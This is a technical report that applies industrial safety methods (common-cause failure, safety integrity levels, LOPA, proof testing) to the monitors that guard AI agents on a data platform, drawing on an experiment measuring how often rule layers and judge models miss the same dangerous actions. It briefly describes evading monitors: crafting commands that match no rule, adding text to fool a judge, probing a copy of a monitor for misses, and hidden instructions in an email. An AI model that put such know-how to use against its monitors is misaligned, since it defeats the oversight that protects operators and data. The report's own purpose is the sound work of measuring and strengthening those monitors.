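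Two comparisons show the main result.

| Pair | Missed alone | Both miss, if independent | Both missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku and Opus | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) |
| Rules and Opus | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) |

The rule layer performed worse than Haiku when each was used alone, but much better when each was paired with Opus. Haiku also missed almost half of the dangerous actions that Opus missed.

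For the two judges, the beta-factor formula gives 0.105β + (0.105(1 − β))² = 0.052, so β is about 0.46, nine times the top of the industrial range. With β at 0.05, the judges would have missed only about 1.5% together. The comparison is rough because an engineer's β describes equipment faults, while this one also reflects actions that were hard to judge.

#### Counting equivalent layers

To compare pairs with different miss rates, Yang converts each joint miss rate into a number of "multiplication-equivalent layers". This is the number of independent layers that would produce the same joint miss rate, if each layer missed at the typical rate for the group. The typical rate, g, is the geometric mean, which for two layers is the square root of the product of their miss rates. The number of layers is then:

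n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

For Haiku and Opus, g is 0.105 and the joint rate is 0.052, so n is about 1.32, which means the second judge adds about a third of an independent layer. For the rules and Opus, n is 2.06. It is slightly above 2 because the pair missed seven actions together, while independence would predict about eight. That difference is well within chance.

If one layer is much more accurate than the other, n stays above 1 even when the weaker layer misses everything the better one misses, because the rate at which both layers miss can't exceed the better layer's own miss rate. Yang therefore reports the lowest possible n with each result. One scoring method in the table counts "review" as a catch, and the other counts it as a miss.

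| Layers combined | n if "review" is a catch | n if "review" is a miss | Floor if "review" is a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any two judges | 1.21 to 1.57 | 1.22 to 1.44 | 1.02 to 1.17 |
| Three Claude judges | 1.47 | 1.46 | 1.13 |
| All four judges | 1.79 | 1.65 | 1.13 |
| Rules and one judge | 1.80 to 2.13 | 1.86 to 2.09 | 1.01 to 1.09 |
| Rules and all four judges | 2.25 | 2.77 | 1.14 |

The four judges together were less effective than the rules combined with any one judge. The figure in the last row is uncertain because only two dangerous actions got past all five layers.

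Choosing judges from different companies helped little. With "review" scored as a miss, GPT-5.5 and Opus had a β of about 0.43, compared with 0.48 for Haiku and Opus. Yang also tested a judge from DeepSeek, a third company, on two of the three sets of actions. Pairing it with each of the other four judges gave 1.26 to 1.34 layers under the same scoring.

#### What a new layer adds

A layer's accuracy on its own was a poor predictor of how many missed actions it would catch when added to other layers. For each of the four possible groups of three judges, Yang counted the actions the group missed that an extra layer would catch. When "review" was scored as a miss, the rule layer caught 86 across the four groups and a fourth judge caught 22. When "review" was scored as a catch, the counts were much closer, at 31 and 21.

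Yang then added rules for cloud services to the rule layer. The layer's own miss rate fell from 13.9% to 11.1%, but it caught no additional action that any group of three judges had missed. On the set covering cloud services, all four judges had already caught every action that the new rules caught. A team tracking only the rule layer's score would not have seen that the combined monitor was no better. New rules would probably help more if they targeted the actions that every layer missed.

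### How far the result goes

The joint miss rate of 1.3% in Yang's experiment does not estimate how often a deliberate attack would succeed, because the test cases were ordinary actions fixed in advance and nobody was trying to get past the monitor. An attacker who knew the rules could write a command that matches none of the 174 patterns, then add text designed to fool the judge.

Yang also didn't establish that the rules and the judges fail independently. The tests detected no significant correlation, but there were few joint misses to analyse. Before collecting the new judges' answers, Yang set a limit that a miss by the judge should change the odds of a miss by the rules by no more than a factor of two in either direction. None of the four pairs met it. For example, the data were consistent with a miss by Haiku doing anything from about halving the odds of a miss by the rules to more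 than doubling them. A looser limit wasn't a useful test, because even a pair of clearly correlated judges passed it.

The evidence that pairing the rules with a judge works better than pairing two judges also depends on combining the actions from all three sets. The rules and a judge did better in each set alone, but the margins of error overlapped.

#### Unfamiliar actions

The rule layer missed about 6% of the dangerous actions in each of two sets, one that developers had tuned it on and one they had used to find and patch gaps. It missed 52.9% (46 of 87) in a third set, which covered cloud services, databases and software supply chains, areas the default rules weren't written for.

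Independence helps little when a layer misses so many actions. If such a layer were fully independent of a judge that misses 10.5%, both would miss the same action about 5.6% of the time, slightly more often than Haiku and Opus did, even though those two models' misses were correlated. A team choosing layers needs to know both how often each layer misses and whether it misses the same actions as the others.

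Yang also ran the rules and the three Claude judges on risky shell commands from RedCode-Exec, a test set by another team. Of the 558 commands that every layer judged, the rules missed 431 and each judge missed between 336 and 407. Yang scored pairs of layers on a scale where 0 means their misses overlap completely and 1 means they are independent. Pairs of a judge and the rules scored 0.43 to 0.49, compared with 0.86 to 1.10 in the main test. Pairs of judges scored 0.11 to 0.19. Pairing a judge with the rules still gave less overlap than pairing two judges, but the misses were far from independent.

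The rules and judges all worked from the text of the action, and none read the current state of a database. Yang's result therefore supports combining different kinds of check, but it doesn't measure how a condition guard like the one on the data platform would combine with a judge. The guard reads information that the judges don't have, so there is reason to expect less overlap, but that needs to be tested separately.

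#### Scoring "review"

GPT-5.5 returned "review" for 47 of the 560 dangerous actions, while the other layers each returned it for between 2 and 17. Yang lists five conclusions that changed depending on how these answers were scored.

| Measure | "Review" is a catch | "Review" is a miss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5's own miss rate | 1.4% | 9.8% |
| Correlation of its misses with those of the other judges | 0.15 to 0.25 | At least 0.33 |
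| Comparisons in which the rules and a judge clearly beat two judges | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Missed actions it catches when added to the Claude judges | 21 | 13 |
| Equivalent layers when paired with one Claude judge | 1.40 to 1.57 | 1.34 to 1.44 |

Under the first scoring, GPT-5.5 looks like the most accurate and most independent judge, but under the second it is an ordinary judge that often returns "review". The right scoring depends on what happens after the monitor returns "review". It is a kind of catch if the action waits until someone has examined it properly, but a miss if nobody is on duty and the action goes ahead after a timeout. The human reviewer is also a layer with a miss rate, which Yang didn't measure.

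#### A judge that changed version

Yang sent the actions to the Opus judge in 112 batches and requested Opus 5 each time, but Opus 4.8 answered 50 of the batches. In 36 of those 50, the only sign of the change was a field recording which model had answered. Opus 4.8 judged 79% of the dangerous actions in the cloud set but only 32% in the set used to tune the rules, so comparing Opus's results across the sets would partly have meant comparing two models.

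Yang had planned to discard answers from the less common version, but the main analysis kept all the answers because discarding those would have left only 279 of the 560 dangerous actions with answers from every layer. Yang then repeated the test with fixed versions of the three Claude models and found the same pattern. With "review" scored as a miss, two judges were equivalent to 1.20 to 1.37 layers, and the rules with a judge were equivalent to 1.88 to 2.18.

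The miss rates of single judges changed much more. With "review" scored as a catch, Sonnet 5 missed 95 dangerous actions in the main test, while the older Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 in the repeat. But Sonnet 4.6 wrongly flagged 76 of the 379 harmless actions, compared with 4 for Sonnet 5. A monitor that uses a model as a judge should therefore request a fixed version, log which version answered, and be retested after any change. If the agent and the judge use the same model name, one unannounced change can affect both on the same day.

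### Shared difficulty

The judges' misses might overlap because the models have similar weaknesses, or because some actions are hard for any judge. Yang tried to separate these explanations by estimating how hard each action was from the other layers' answers. Depending on the layers and the scoring, difficulty explained between 31.8% and 61.8% of the excess joint misses, so the data don't settle the question.

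Software engineers met the same problem decades ago, when some proposed making critical software more reliable by having separate teams write several versions of a program from one specification. In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether such versions fail independently. They had 27 programmers at two universities each write a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor, without communicating with one another, and ran the programs on a million random inputs. The programs failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

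Eckhardt and Lee had explained a year earlier why this can happen even if the versions share nothing but the task. Let d be the probability that a newly written version fails on a particular input. Hard inputs have a high d and easy ones a low d. Two separately written versions both fail on that input with probability d², so the joint failure rate is the average of d² over all inputs:

average of d² = p² + variance of d

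Here p, the average of d, is the failure rate of a single version. The joint rate equals p² only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose 90% of inputs are easy, with a 1% chance of failure, and 10% are hard, with a 50% chance. A single version fails on 5.9% of inputs. If failures were independent, two versions would both fail on 0.35% of inputs, but they actually both fail on 2.5%. Fitting the beta-factor model to these results gives a β of about 0.40, although the two versions have no component in common. The 0.46 for Haiku and Opus therefore doesn't prove that the models share a flaw.

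Littlewood and Miller later extended the theory to versions built by different methods. The chance that both versions fail together then depends on whether the inputs that are hard for one method are also hard for the other. This would explain why pairing with the rule layer worked better. Text patterns miss a dangerous command with unfamiliar wording, while a judge may recognize the danger from its meaning.

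#### Programs written by coding agents

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI coding agents instead of human programmers. It used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the original entry test of 200 cases.

Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million random inputs, whereas independent failures would have produced about 115 such cases. Changing the language or the agent didn't remove the overlap. Many of the programs made the same mistake. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they computed the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them.

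Extra versions were still useful. Ron and colleagues combined the programs in every possible group of three and took the majority answer. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and no group failed more than 419 times, while the worst single program failed 10,469 times. Majority voting mainly protected against picking a very bad program, and it couldn't correct a mistake that two of the three programs shared.

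Common-cause failure matters for monitors because teams increasingly have models write the guard's code. If two models each write a guard from the same hazard matrix, and the matrix omits a table that can hold references, both guards will allow the same unsafe deletions.

### What agent layers share

A team cannot remove shared difficulty completely, but it can find the components its layers share and decide which are worth separating. The table uses the data platform as its example.

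| Shared cause | How it defeats two layers | Remedy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model family | The agent and the judge make the same mistake about what a command does | Use fixed rules for anything a program can check | Someone has to write the rules and keep them current |
| Prompt and context | An email with hidden instructions misleads both models | Give the judge only the pending action and trusted state | The judge blocks more legitimate exceptions because it lacks the background |
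| State source | The guard and the judge both use an outdated copy of the reference table | Have one layer use a different source, such as the access log | Another query per action, and a rule for disagreements |
| Credentials | Someone who takes over the agent's account can also change the monitor's settings | Use separate accounts, and keep the agent's account away from the monitor | More accounts to manage, and slower emergency repairs |
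| Host | One crashed machine stops both the monitor and its backup trip | Run them on separate machines | A second system to maintain, and a short network delay |
| Rule author | One person's wrong assumption appears in every layer | Have someone else search for hazards without seeing the first list | Specialist time, and two lists to reconcile |

Outside Yang's study too, there is only weak evidence that using a different vendor's model solves the problem of a shared model family. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while random choice would give 33%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even from different companies,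 so a more accurate model may not be a better choice for a second protection layer.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured a panel of nine models from seven families on tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The panel was worth about two independent votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Ghanem and Al-Bander convert Kohli's result into a β of about 0.46, assuming each judge has a 10% miss rate. This matches the value for Yang's two judges, probably by coincidence, since the tasks and calculations differ. Both values are far above the industrial range.

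A team that uses one judge shouldn't claim much extra protection from adding a second. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) cites a system of three agents in which joint errors were 3.5 times as common as independence would predict. More than half of the system's errors occurred when the agents agreed, so agreement between models is weak evidence that an action is safe.

The state source is easy to overlook because the layers that use it can look very different. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks up the official hazard warnings for a chemical. One agent finds the web page, another captures it as images, and a third reads the warnings. The researchers replaced the third agent with three different models that vote. If the first agent finds the wrong page, all three models read it, and voting can't correct the error.

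Fixed code can also inherit a fault through the connection it reads from. Ghanem and Al-Bander give the example of a connector that cuts off long responses. On the data platform, if such a connector returned only the first 1,000 references, two separate guards could both find no references to an artifact whose references come later in the list. The known test row that serves as a live zero would expose this fault only if it came at the end of the list.

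When the same person writes the rules for more than one layer, the dependence is harder to find than shared software because a software inventory doesn't show it. Ghanem and Al-Bander note that a checking program can share no components with the agent and still repeat a mistake in the specification both were built from. A second person who reviews the existing hazard list may accept its assumptions, so it is better for that person to start from the database and list every table that can hold a reference. This extra work makes the most sense for irreversible actions.

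Sometimes a team can't find out what two layers share, for example when a vendor won't name the model behind its monitoring product. Ghanem and Al-Bander's grading scheme gives such a layer little credit for independence until the vendor discloses more.

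## Safety integrity levels: how much risk reduction a monitor can claim

Yang's best pair of layers, the rules and the Opus judge, missed 1.3% of dangerous actions. Whether that is good enough depends on how many dangerous actions the agent proposes and how much harm the company will accept. Process engineers answer the same question for every safety function by setting a target failure probability, and they group the targets into four safety integrity levels (SILs).

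### The four bands

A SIL applies to one safety function, such as closing the inlet valve at 19.92 m, and not to a device or a whole safety system. *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)* (Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee, 2025) describes the three modes of operation in IEC 61511. A function in low-demand mode is needed at most once a year, one in high-demand mode is needed more often than that, and one in continuous mode keeps the process safe as part of normal operation.

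Engineers rate a low-demand function by its average probability of failure on demand (PFD) and a continuous one by its frequency of dangerous failures per hour. For high-demand functions, IEC 61511 permits either measure and gives no guidance on which to choose.

| SIL | Low demand: average PFD | High or continuous demand: dangerous failures per hour | The same frequency as one failure every |
|---|---|---|---|
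| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 0.000001 to 0.00001 | 11 to 114 years |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 0.0000001 to 0.000001 | 114 to 1,140 years |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 0.00000001 to 0.0000001 | 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 0.000000001 to 0.00000001 | 11,400 to 114,000 years |

Lundteigen's university lecture notes, *Functional Safety* (2026), use the example of a function with a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.005. It may fail no more than once in 200 demands, so accidents are 200 times rarer than demands. Engineers call this 200 the risk reduction factor, which is 1 divided by the PFD. A function with a PFD above 0.1 doesn't reach SIL 1. Some industries exclude SIL 4 because they consider it unrealistic to build and operate, although railway signalling relies on it.

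### Layers of protection analysis on the data platform

Analysts usually find the target in a process plant with layers of protection analysis (LOPA), taking one cause and one consequence at a time. They estimate how often the cause occurs, multiply that frequency by the PFD of each independent layer, and compare the result with the frequency they can tolerate. If the result is too high, the ratio of the two frequencies is the risk reduction that a new layer has to provide.

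Suppose the agent on the data platform proposes 2,000 destructive actions a year and 1% of them are unsafe. The company will tolerate one harmful effect in ten years.

- Demands on the monitor: 2,000 × 0.01 = 20 a year
- Tolerable harmful effects: 0.1 a year
- Required PFD: 0.1 / 20 = 0.005

Yang's measured miss rates show how several stacks would perform against this target if the platform's unsafe actions were as hard to catch as those in the test.

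| Layers | Share of dangerous actions missed | Harmful effects a year |
|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 13.4% | 2.7 |
| Opus alone | 10.5% | 2.1 |
| Haiku and Opus | 5.2% | 1.0 |
| Rules and Opus | 1.3% | 0.25 |
| Rules and all four judges | 0.36% (2 of 560) | 0.07 |
| Target | 0.5% | 0.1 |

The rules with Opus would allow one harmful effect every four years, which is two and a half times the target. Only the full stack of five layers gets below the target, but that result is based on two misses, which are too few to rely on. At 95% confidence, the stack's true miss rate could be as high as 1.1%, or 0.22 harmful effects a year.

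Zheng and colleagues' condition guard caught every hazard in its rules but none outside them. The PFD of such a guard is therefore at least the share of unsafe proposals that involve an unlisted hazard. To meet the target alone, the guard would need rules that cover all but one in 200 unsafe proposals. If it were backed up by a judge that missed 10.5% of the unsafe proposals that got past it, the rules could leave out nearly one in 20 unsafe proposals. Finding missing hazards would probably reduce the risk more than any other change to the guard.

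The team can also reduce the number of demands. If only 0.1% of a better agent's proposals were unsafe, there would be two demands a year and the required PFD would be 0.05. Retries increase the number of demands. With the least helpful notice that Zheng and colleagues tested, models tried again after 48.2% of blocks. If models retried at that rate after every block, 20 unsafe proposals would turn into about 39. A fixed rule gives a repeated request the same answer while the state is unchanged, but a judge whose answers vary could make a mistake on any retry.

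Other layers can provide part of the required risk reduction if they are independent of the monitor. If staff can restore a deleted file from backup in nine cases out of ten, the monitor's probability of failure on demand (PFD) for permanent data loss can be as high as 0.05. The backup does not relax the PFD required for wrongly granted roles, because restoring files does not revoke a role.

The example also counts every harmful effect equally. Pan and colleagues note that most AI agent failures are benign while a few are catastrophic, and measure risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by its average severity. Losing one scratch file in ten years is a much smaller risk than losing one customer database in ten years, so a real analysis would set a separate target for each.

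### A hidden fault and the test interval

At 20 demands a year, the platform's monitor operates in high-demand mode, so the low-demand table, which puts a PFD of 0.005 in the SIL 2 band, does not show that the platform needs a SIL 2 monitor. The mode matters because a hardware PFD measures the average fraction of time that a device is unable to respond to a demand.

Consider a high-level switch that works until it breaks, then stays broken without anyone noticing until the next test. It breaks at a constant rate λ, and a technician tests it at intervals of T and repairs any fault. At time t after a test, the chance that it has already broken is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when λt is small. This chance rises steadily from zero just after one test to λT just before the next, so its average is half the final value:

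average PFD = (1/T) × ∫ λt dt (from 0 to T) = λT/2

King's *SIL Determination and High Demand Mode* uses the example of a function that fails dangerously once in 25 years, so λ is 0.04 a year. With yearly testing, its average PFD is 0.04 × 1 / 2 = 0.02. If a demand comes once in ten years, the accident rate is 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002 a year, or one in 500 years.

King then raises the demand rate to 100 a year. The same multiplication gives two accidents a year, which makes no sense for equipment that breaks once in 25 years. When demands are frequent, the first one after the fault causes an accident, and the accident reveals the fault. King therefore uses a different formula, where D is the demand rate:

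accidents per year = λ(1 − e^(−DT/2))

The accident rate is close to D × λT/2, the low-demand result, when the demand rate D is small, and it levels off at λ as D grows. At 100 demands a year, the accident rate is 0.04 a year, whereas the low-demand formula would give two.

Using the wrong calculation can change the SIL. King describes a drum that receives surplus gas in an oil and gas plant, where operators expected 22 demands a year on the pressure protection. The low-demand calculation gave a required PFD of 0.0023, which is SIL 2. The high-demand calculation gave a limit of one dangerous failure in 20 years, which is only SIL 1. In five samples from the process industry, between 1% and 10% of safety functions were in high-demand mode, so ordinary plants can have this problem too.

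The difference is even larger for the data platform. One harmful effect in ten years is about 0.0000114 an hour, slightly outside the SIL 1 band. The same target therefore requires SIL 2 under one table and no SIL under the other.

#### Which calculation suits a monitor

King's formula suits some faults in a monitor. Suppose that about once every two years, an administrator accidentally removes the monitor's permission to block writes, and that the team tests the monitor monthly. Then λ is 0.5 a year, T is 1/12 of a year, and the average PFD from this fault is about 0.021, four times the target. With 20 demands a year, King's formula gives 0.28 harmful effects a year.

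That figure assumes that someone notices the first harmful effect and repairs the monitor. Unlike an explosion, a wrongly deleted archive may go unnoticed until the finance team tries to open it months later. Until then, the broken monitor keeps letting unsafe actions through. In that case the simple multiplication is right after all, and gives 0.42 harmful effects a year.

More frequent testing easily solves this problem. A daily test would cut the figure to about 0.014. Plants can rarely test more often. In one example, Lundteigen and colleagues calculate that a pressure function with 20 demands a year would need 36 tests a year, and 359 if the accident target were ten times stricter. They consider such frequent testing unrealistic, partly because it would wear out the equipment, but testing doesn't wear out a software monitor.

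A judge that misreads a particular kind of command does so from its first day, rather than breaking between tests, so neither formula describes it. Its miss rate is the share of demands on which it errs. At a 1.3% miss rate, 20 demands a year produce 0.26 harmful effects a year, however often the same test is run. The rate of harmful effects has no upper limit like λ, because the judge stays just as likely to err on the next demand.

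### Random and systematic failure

Safety engineers distinguish random hardware failures from systematic failures. A random hardware failure happens at an unpredictable time, for example when a relay's contacts weld together. A systematic failure follows from a definite cause, and removing it requires changing the design, manufacturing process, procedures or documentation. The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), takes this definition from IEC 61508.

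Software has only systematic failures, because code doesn't wear out. Early safety engineers concentrated on random hardware failures, then shifted their emphasis to systematic ones as software took over safety functions. According to Lundteigen, many engineers in the 1980s doubted that software belonged in a safety system, arguing that a software fault could stay hidden until some unusual condition triggered it.

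IEC 61508 sets requirements for software development that become stricter at higher SILs. The recommended techniques include formal methods, independent monitors of a different design, and tracing each safety requirement to the software requirements that implement it. A SIL therefore depends on how the software was developed as well as on the calculated probability of failure on demand (PFD). A team whose hardware has a calculated PFD of 0.005 can still fall short of SIL 2 if it developed the software carelessly.

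A team can follow most of these practices for a condition guard written in ordinary code. They are much harder to apply to a judge model, because nobody wrote a specification that its behaviour should match. ISO/IEC gives the example of a system that must detect every pedestrian on a road. It is hard to list every form a pedestrian can take, such as a person in a wheelchair. The requirement "Block every command that would damage the company's data" has the same problem.

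### What a clean test can support

A systematic fault can still have a probability of causing a failure if demands vary. The judge may always miss a certain command, but the next demand may or may not contain it. Engineers can therefore estimate the miss rate by testing the monitor on a sample of demands.

If the true miss rate is p, the chance of no misses in n independent demands is (1 − p)^n. To rule out a miss rate of p at 95% confidence, the tester needs this chance to be at most 5%:

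n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

For a miss rate of 1%, this gives 299 demands. A monitor that misses 1% or more of demands would pass a test of that size at most one time in 20.

| Miss rate to rule out | Demands needed with no misses | Demands needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | About 470 |
| 0.5% (the platform's target) | 598 | About 950 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | About 4,740 |

Even a monitor that caught all 560 dangerous actions in Yang's test would have fallen just short of the 598 needed to support the platform's target. At 20 real demands a year, collecting 598 would take about 30 years. The team therefore has to build most of its test cases and show that they resemble the real ones.

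The trials used to estimate a monitor's miss rate also have to be independent. Zheng and colleagues recorded no unsafe writes in 1,600 harmful trials, but these were 20 repeats of 80 combinations of an operation and a harmful change. Repeats help find timing faults but reveal little about untested operations. Treating all 1,600 trials as independent would limit the miss rate to about 0.2%, while counting each combination once gives a limit of about 3.7%. Even the higher limit requires the 80 combinations to be a fair sample of the platform's unsafe actions.

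### Attackers, new tasks and updates

The calculation assumes that future demands come from the same mix as the test cases. ISO/IEC likewise says that, for AI systems generally, a statistical limit on errors depends on the test data being similar enough to production data. An agent's work can violate that assumption in at least three ways.

An attacker can search for commands that a monitor misses. Suppose a monitor misses 0.1% of dangerous commands, and an attacker can try 3,000 varied dangerous commands on a copy of it. The attacker should expect to find about three that get through, and can then reuse one of them in every attack. The average miss rate is still useful for estimating the risk from accidents, but a company should not multiply it by the expected number of attacks to estimate how many will succeed.

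New tasks can raise the miss rate without any change to the monitor. Yang's rule layer missed about 6% of dangerous actions in familiar areas and 52.9% in the set that covered cloud services. If actions like those in the cloud set grew to a fifth of all demands, the layer's overall miss rate would rise from 6% to about 15%.

Model updates can change both the PFD a monitor achieves and the PFD it needs. A new judge has a different miss rate, and Yang's Opus judge changed version partway through an experiment. A new agent model can propose unsafe actions at a different rate and of different kinds. If the share of proposed actions that are unsafe rose from 1% to 3%, the required PFD would fall from 0.005 to about 0.0017, and a monitor that had just met the old target would have a PFD three times the new one.

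Testers may also want more examples of rare but serious hazards than a representative sample would contain. ISO/IEC suggests including events in proportion to their risk instead of their frequency. This is sensible for finding faults, but the results estimate the miss rate in use only if the tester weights each kind of case by how often it occurs in use.

### Proof tests and change control

A proof test in a plant exercises a safety function from sensor to valve to find hidden faults. A monitor needs an equivalent test, because checking that its process is running isn't enough. For the data platform, a test program could create an artifact with a known reference and ask to delete it by the same route the agent uses. The test passes if the monitor reads the reference, blocks the deletion, returns the right reason and writes a log entry. The program then removes the reference and checks that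 the same request succeeds.

The trip needs its own test. A dummy agent deletes scratch files until the monitor stops it. The tester measures how long the stop took and confirms that no deletions followed. Any bypass used for the test has to be removed when the test ends, as the forgotten lever at Buncefield shows.

Lundteigen and colleagues suggest that plants could count a successful response to a real demand as a partial test. A team can count a monitor's real blocks the same way, because each one is good evidence that the chain worked at that moment. But neither a real block nor a proof test provides much evidence about other kinds of command, so even a team that runs a perfect proof test every hour still needs the larger sample of varied cases.

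Change control determines when old evidence is no longer valid. Pan and colleagues recommend documenting every change to a prompt, policy, model, tool, skill or workflow and retesting whatever it affects. On the data platform, the tests required depend on what changed.

| Change | Evidence that expires | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New agent model or prompt | The 1% share of unsafe proposals, and the mix of hazards | Count unsafe proposals in a trial with no real effects, then redo the LOPA |
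| New judge model or prompt | The judge's miss rate, and its overlap with other layers | The full set of varied demands |
| Edited permissive | Results for the actions it covers | Paired safe and unsafe cases for those actions |
| New tool or database table | The claim that the hazard list is complete | The hazard study for that tool or table, then its new cases |
| New account or permissions for the monitor | The last proof test | The proof test, before the agent resumes |

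The judge needs the full set because its behaviours are hard to separate. ISO/IEC notes that adding training data to reduce one risk can affect how a model handles others. A small edit to a judge's prompt could plausibly have a similar effect, whereas editing a permissive affects only the actions that use it.

The team also needs new test cases after it fixes a miss. If it reruns the same 598 cases, a clean result is evidence that the fix worked but no longer supports a limit of 0.5%, because the team has adjusted the monitor to those cases. Frequent updates therefore require many new cases, which is a good reason to use fixed rules for conditions that a program can check.

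### The standards for AI in safety functions

The British Standards Institution still lists ISO/IEC TR 5469 as current. The report sets no requirements, so nobody can certify a monitor against it. It does offer a useful classification, which combines how a system uses AI with how well existing methods can assure it.

The usage levels run from A to D. A judge that can allow an action without human approval would be at level A1, the most demanding, because it makes automated decisions inside the safety function. A model that only helps write the guard's code would be at level B. The agent fits level C, which covers AI outside the safety function that can still affect it indirectly. Examples include AI that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system, as the agent does whenever it proposes an unsafe action. Level D is for AI that engineers have isolated so that it cannot affect the safety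 function.

The other part of the classification has three classes. Engineers can develop Class I technology under existing safety standards. Class II technology needs additional methods, which engineers can identify. When the report came out in 2024, no known set of methods reduced the risk of Class III technology enough. Deep learning models usually belong in Class II or III, and it is hard to see how a general-purpose language model used as a judge could belong in Class I. ISO/IEC also notes that some safety standards explicitly forbid AI.

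The ISO/IEC TS 22440 series of technical specifications is meant to go further. Part 1 will set requirements for AI inside safety functions, for conventional safety functions that guard AI systems, and for AI used to develop safety functions. The German standards body DIN lists Part 1 as a project. Part 3, which contains examples, was a committee draft when ISO/IEC closed the comment period on April 11, 2026. The draft scope that BSI published also covers how security threats can affect safety.

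Even a finished specification may not suit the data platform well, because ISO/IEC defines harm as injury to people or damage to property or the environment. An agent that opens a valve can clearly cause such harm, but an agent that deletes a sales report may not.

### Criticism of safety integrity levels

Some of the criticism concerns how people apply SILs. After Buncefield, British fuel depots had to determine the SIL of their overfill protection by June 2007. The Buncefield Standards Task Group, a group of regulators and industry representatives, proposed LOPA as the common method. According to UKOPA (2008), an association of pipeline operators, regulators reviewed a sample of these assessments and found fundamental errors. If specialists made such errors on a tank with one inlet and a known filling rate, a software team applying LOPA to an agent for the first time should expect to make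 them too.

A more basic objection is that the probability of failure on demand (PFD) leaves out too much. Lundteigen acknowledges that it doesn't cover every type of failure, and that it depends on uncertain data and on assumptions about how well tests find faults. Following the development process for SIL 2 also doesn't prove that the result fails less than once in 100 demands. The safety consultant Felix Redmill wrote in 2000 about the misuse of SILs, including the different ways standards define them. People also assign SILs to things that can't have one, such as software on its own.

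Lundteigen defends the SIL by arguing that it serves a different purpose from the PFD. The PFD expresses how much risk reduction a function needs, but is little help in designing the hardware, writing the software or organising the work. The SIL links that target to requirements for all three. This is a good argument in an industry with decades of experience of which practices suit each level. Agent monitors have no such record, so calling one "SIL 2" would imply a level of assurance that the evidence doesn't support.

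The LOPA calculation is still worth doing because the team has to write down how many unsafe actions it expects and how much harm it accepts, and anyone can then challenge those figures. A defensible claim for the platform would be something like "no misses in 598 varied deletion requests, with version 12 of the rules and this judge model, in November", which is less impressive than a SIL but which a customer could check.

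### An attempt to quantify residual risk

*From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more detailed calculation than LOPA. It first describes a failure as a path through seven layers: physical state, sensors, data, computing, actuators, environment and time. For a bank's loan-processing agent, the path starts with a corrupted record, which leads to a wrong decision, then a delayed review, then misuse of the bank's workflow.

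They then calculate a risk score for the path:

risk = (frequency × reachability × exploitability × severity × amplification) / K

Reachability and exploitability describe how easily an attack can follow the path, and amplification describes how far the damage spreads. K measures how well the controls work. To calculate K, Karim and colleagues model the system as moving at random between states such as safe, compromised, detected, contained and catastrophic. K is the chance of reaching the catastrophic state within a set time without the controls, divided by the chance with them.

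If the monitor is the only control, K plays the same role as the risk reduction factor in LOPA, which makes the two examples easier to judge.

| | Warehouse robot | Loan-processing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe with controls, within 0.75 seconds | 50.6% | 22.3% |
| K | 1.53 | 1.34 |
| Chance without controls, calculated from K | 77% | 30% |
| Risk score | 2,563,283 | 966,412 |
| 95th percentile of the simulated score | 6,766,279 | 2,348,066 |

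A function needs a risk reduction factor of more than 10 to reach SIL 1, so controls with a K of about 1.5 would be very weak by industrial standards. But the values come from parameters chosen for the demonstration, not from measurements of a robot or bank. Karim and colleagues state that the scores are only for comparison and are not in units of money or physical loss, so the seven-digit precision means little.

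The framework may be more useful for deciding which control to improve. When Karim and colleagues weakened the controls one at a time, poor detection raised the loan agent's score the most, and either poor detection or a poor response raised the robot's score the most. But these rankings also depend on the assumed rates, and the formula treats the factors in the numerator as independent. An attacker who finds an easy path may well use it more often, which would link exploitability to frequency.

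LOPA needs fewer inputs, and a company can count the most important ones. It could estimate the number of unsafe proposals from a year of the data platform's logs, if someone also checked a sample of the actions the monitor allowed. The first task Karim and colleagues list for future research is to replace their assigned values with measurements from working systems.

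## Spurious trips against missed hazards: thresholds and voting

A monitor that blocked every action would have a PFD of zero and meet the data platform's target of 0.005, but it would also keep the agent from doing any work. A safety integrity level limits only missed hazards, so a designer has to limit spurious trips separately. Many changes that reduce one kind of error increase the other.

### Restarts, bypasses and lost trust

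A spurious trip usually takes a plant to its safe state, and IEC 61508 counts the fault behind it as a safe failure, but the plant then has to restart. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Investigations of Incidents during Startups and Shutdowns*, incidents happen five times more often during startup than during normal operation. A 2010 study of refineries found that half of all incidents happened during startups, shutdowns and other infrequent events. The factor of five comes from 1992 loss data, but the explanation still holds. Staff are following procedures they seldom use, and they may also be in a hurry. AIChE's *Process Upsets Require Focus* warns that after an unplanned shutdown, people tend to repeat whatever fixed the problem last time instead of looking for the cause.

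Some spurious trips are dangerous in themselves. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips* gives the example of an airbag that inflates while someone is driving. A milder case is an agent monitor that halts a healthy migration after 20 of its 40 jobs.

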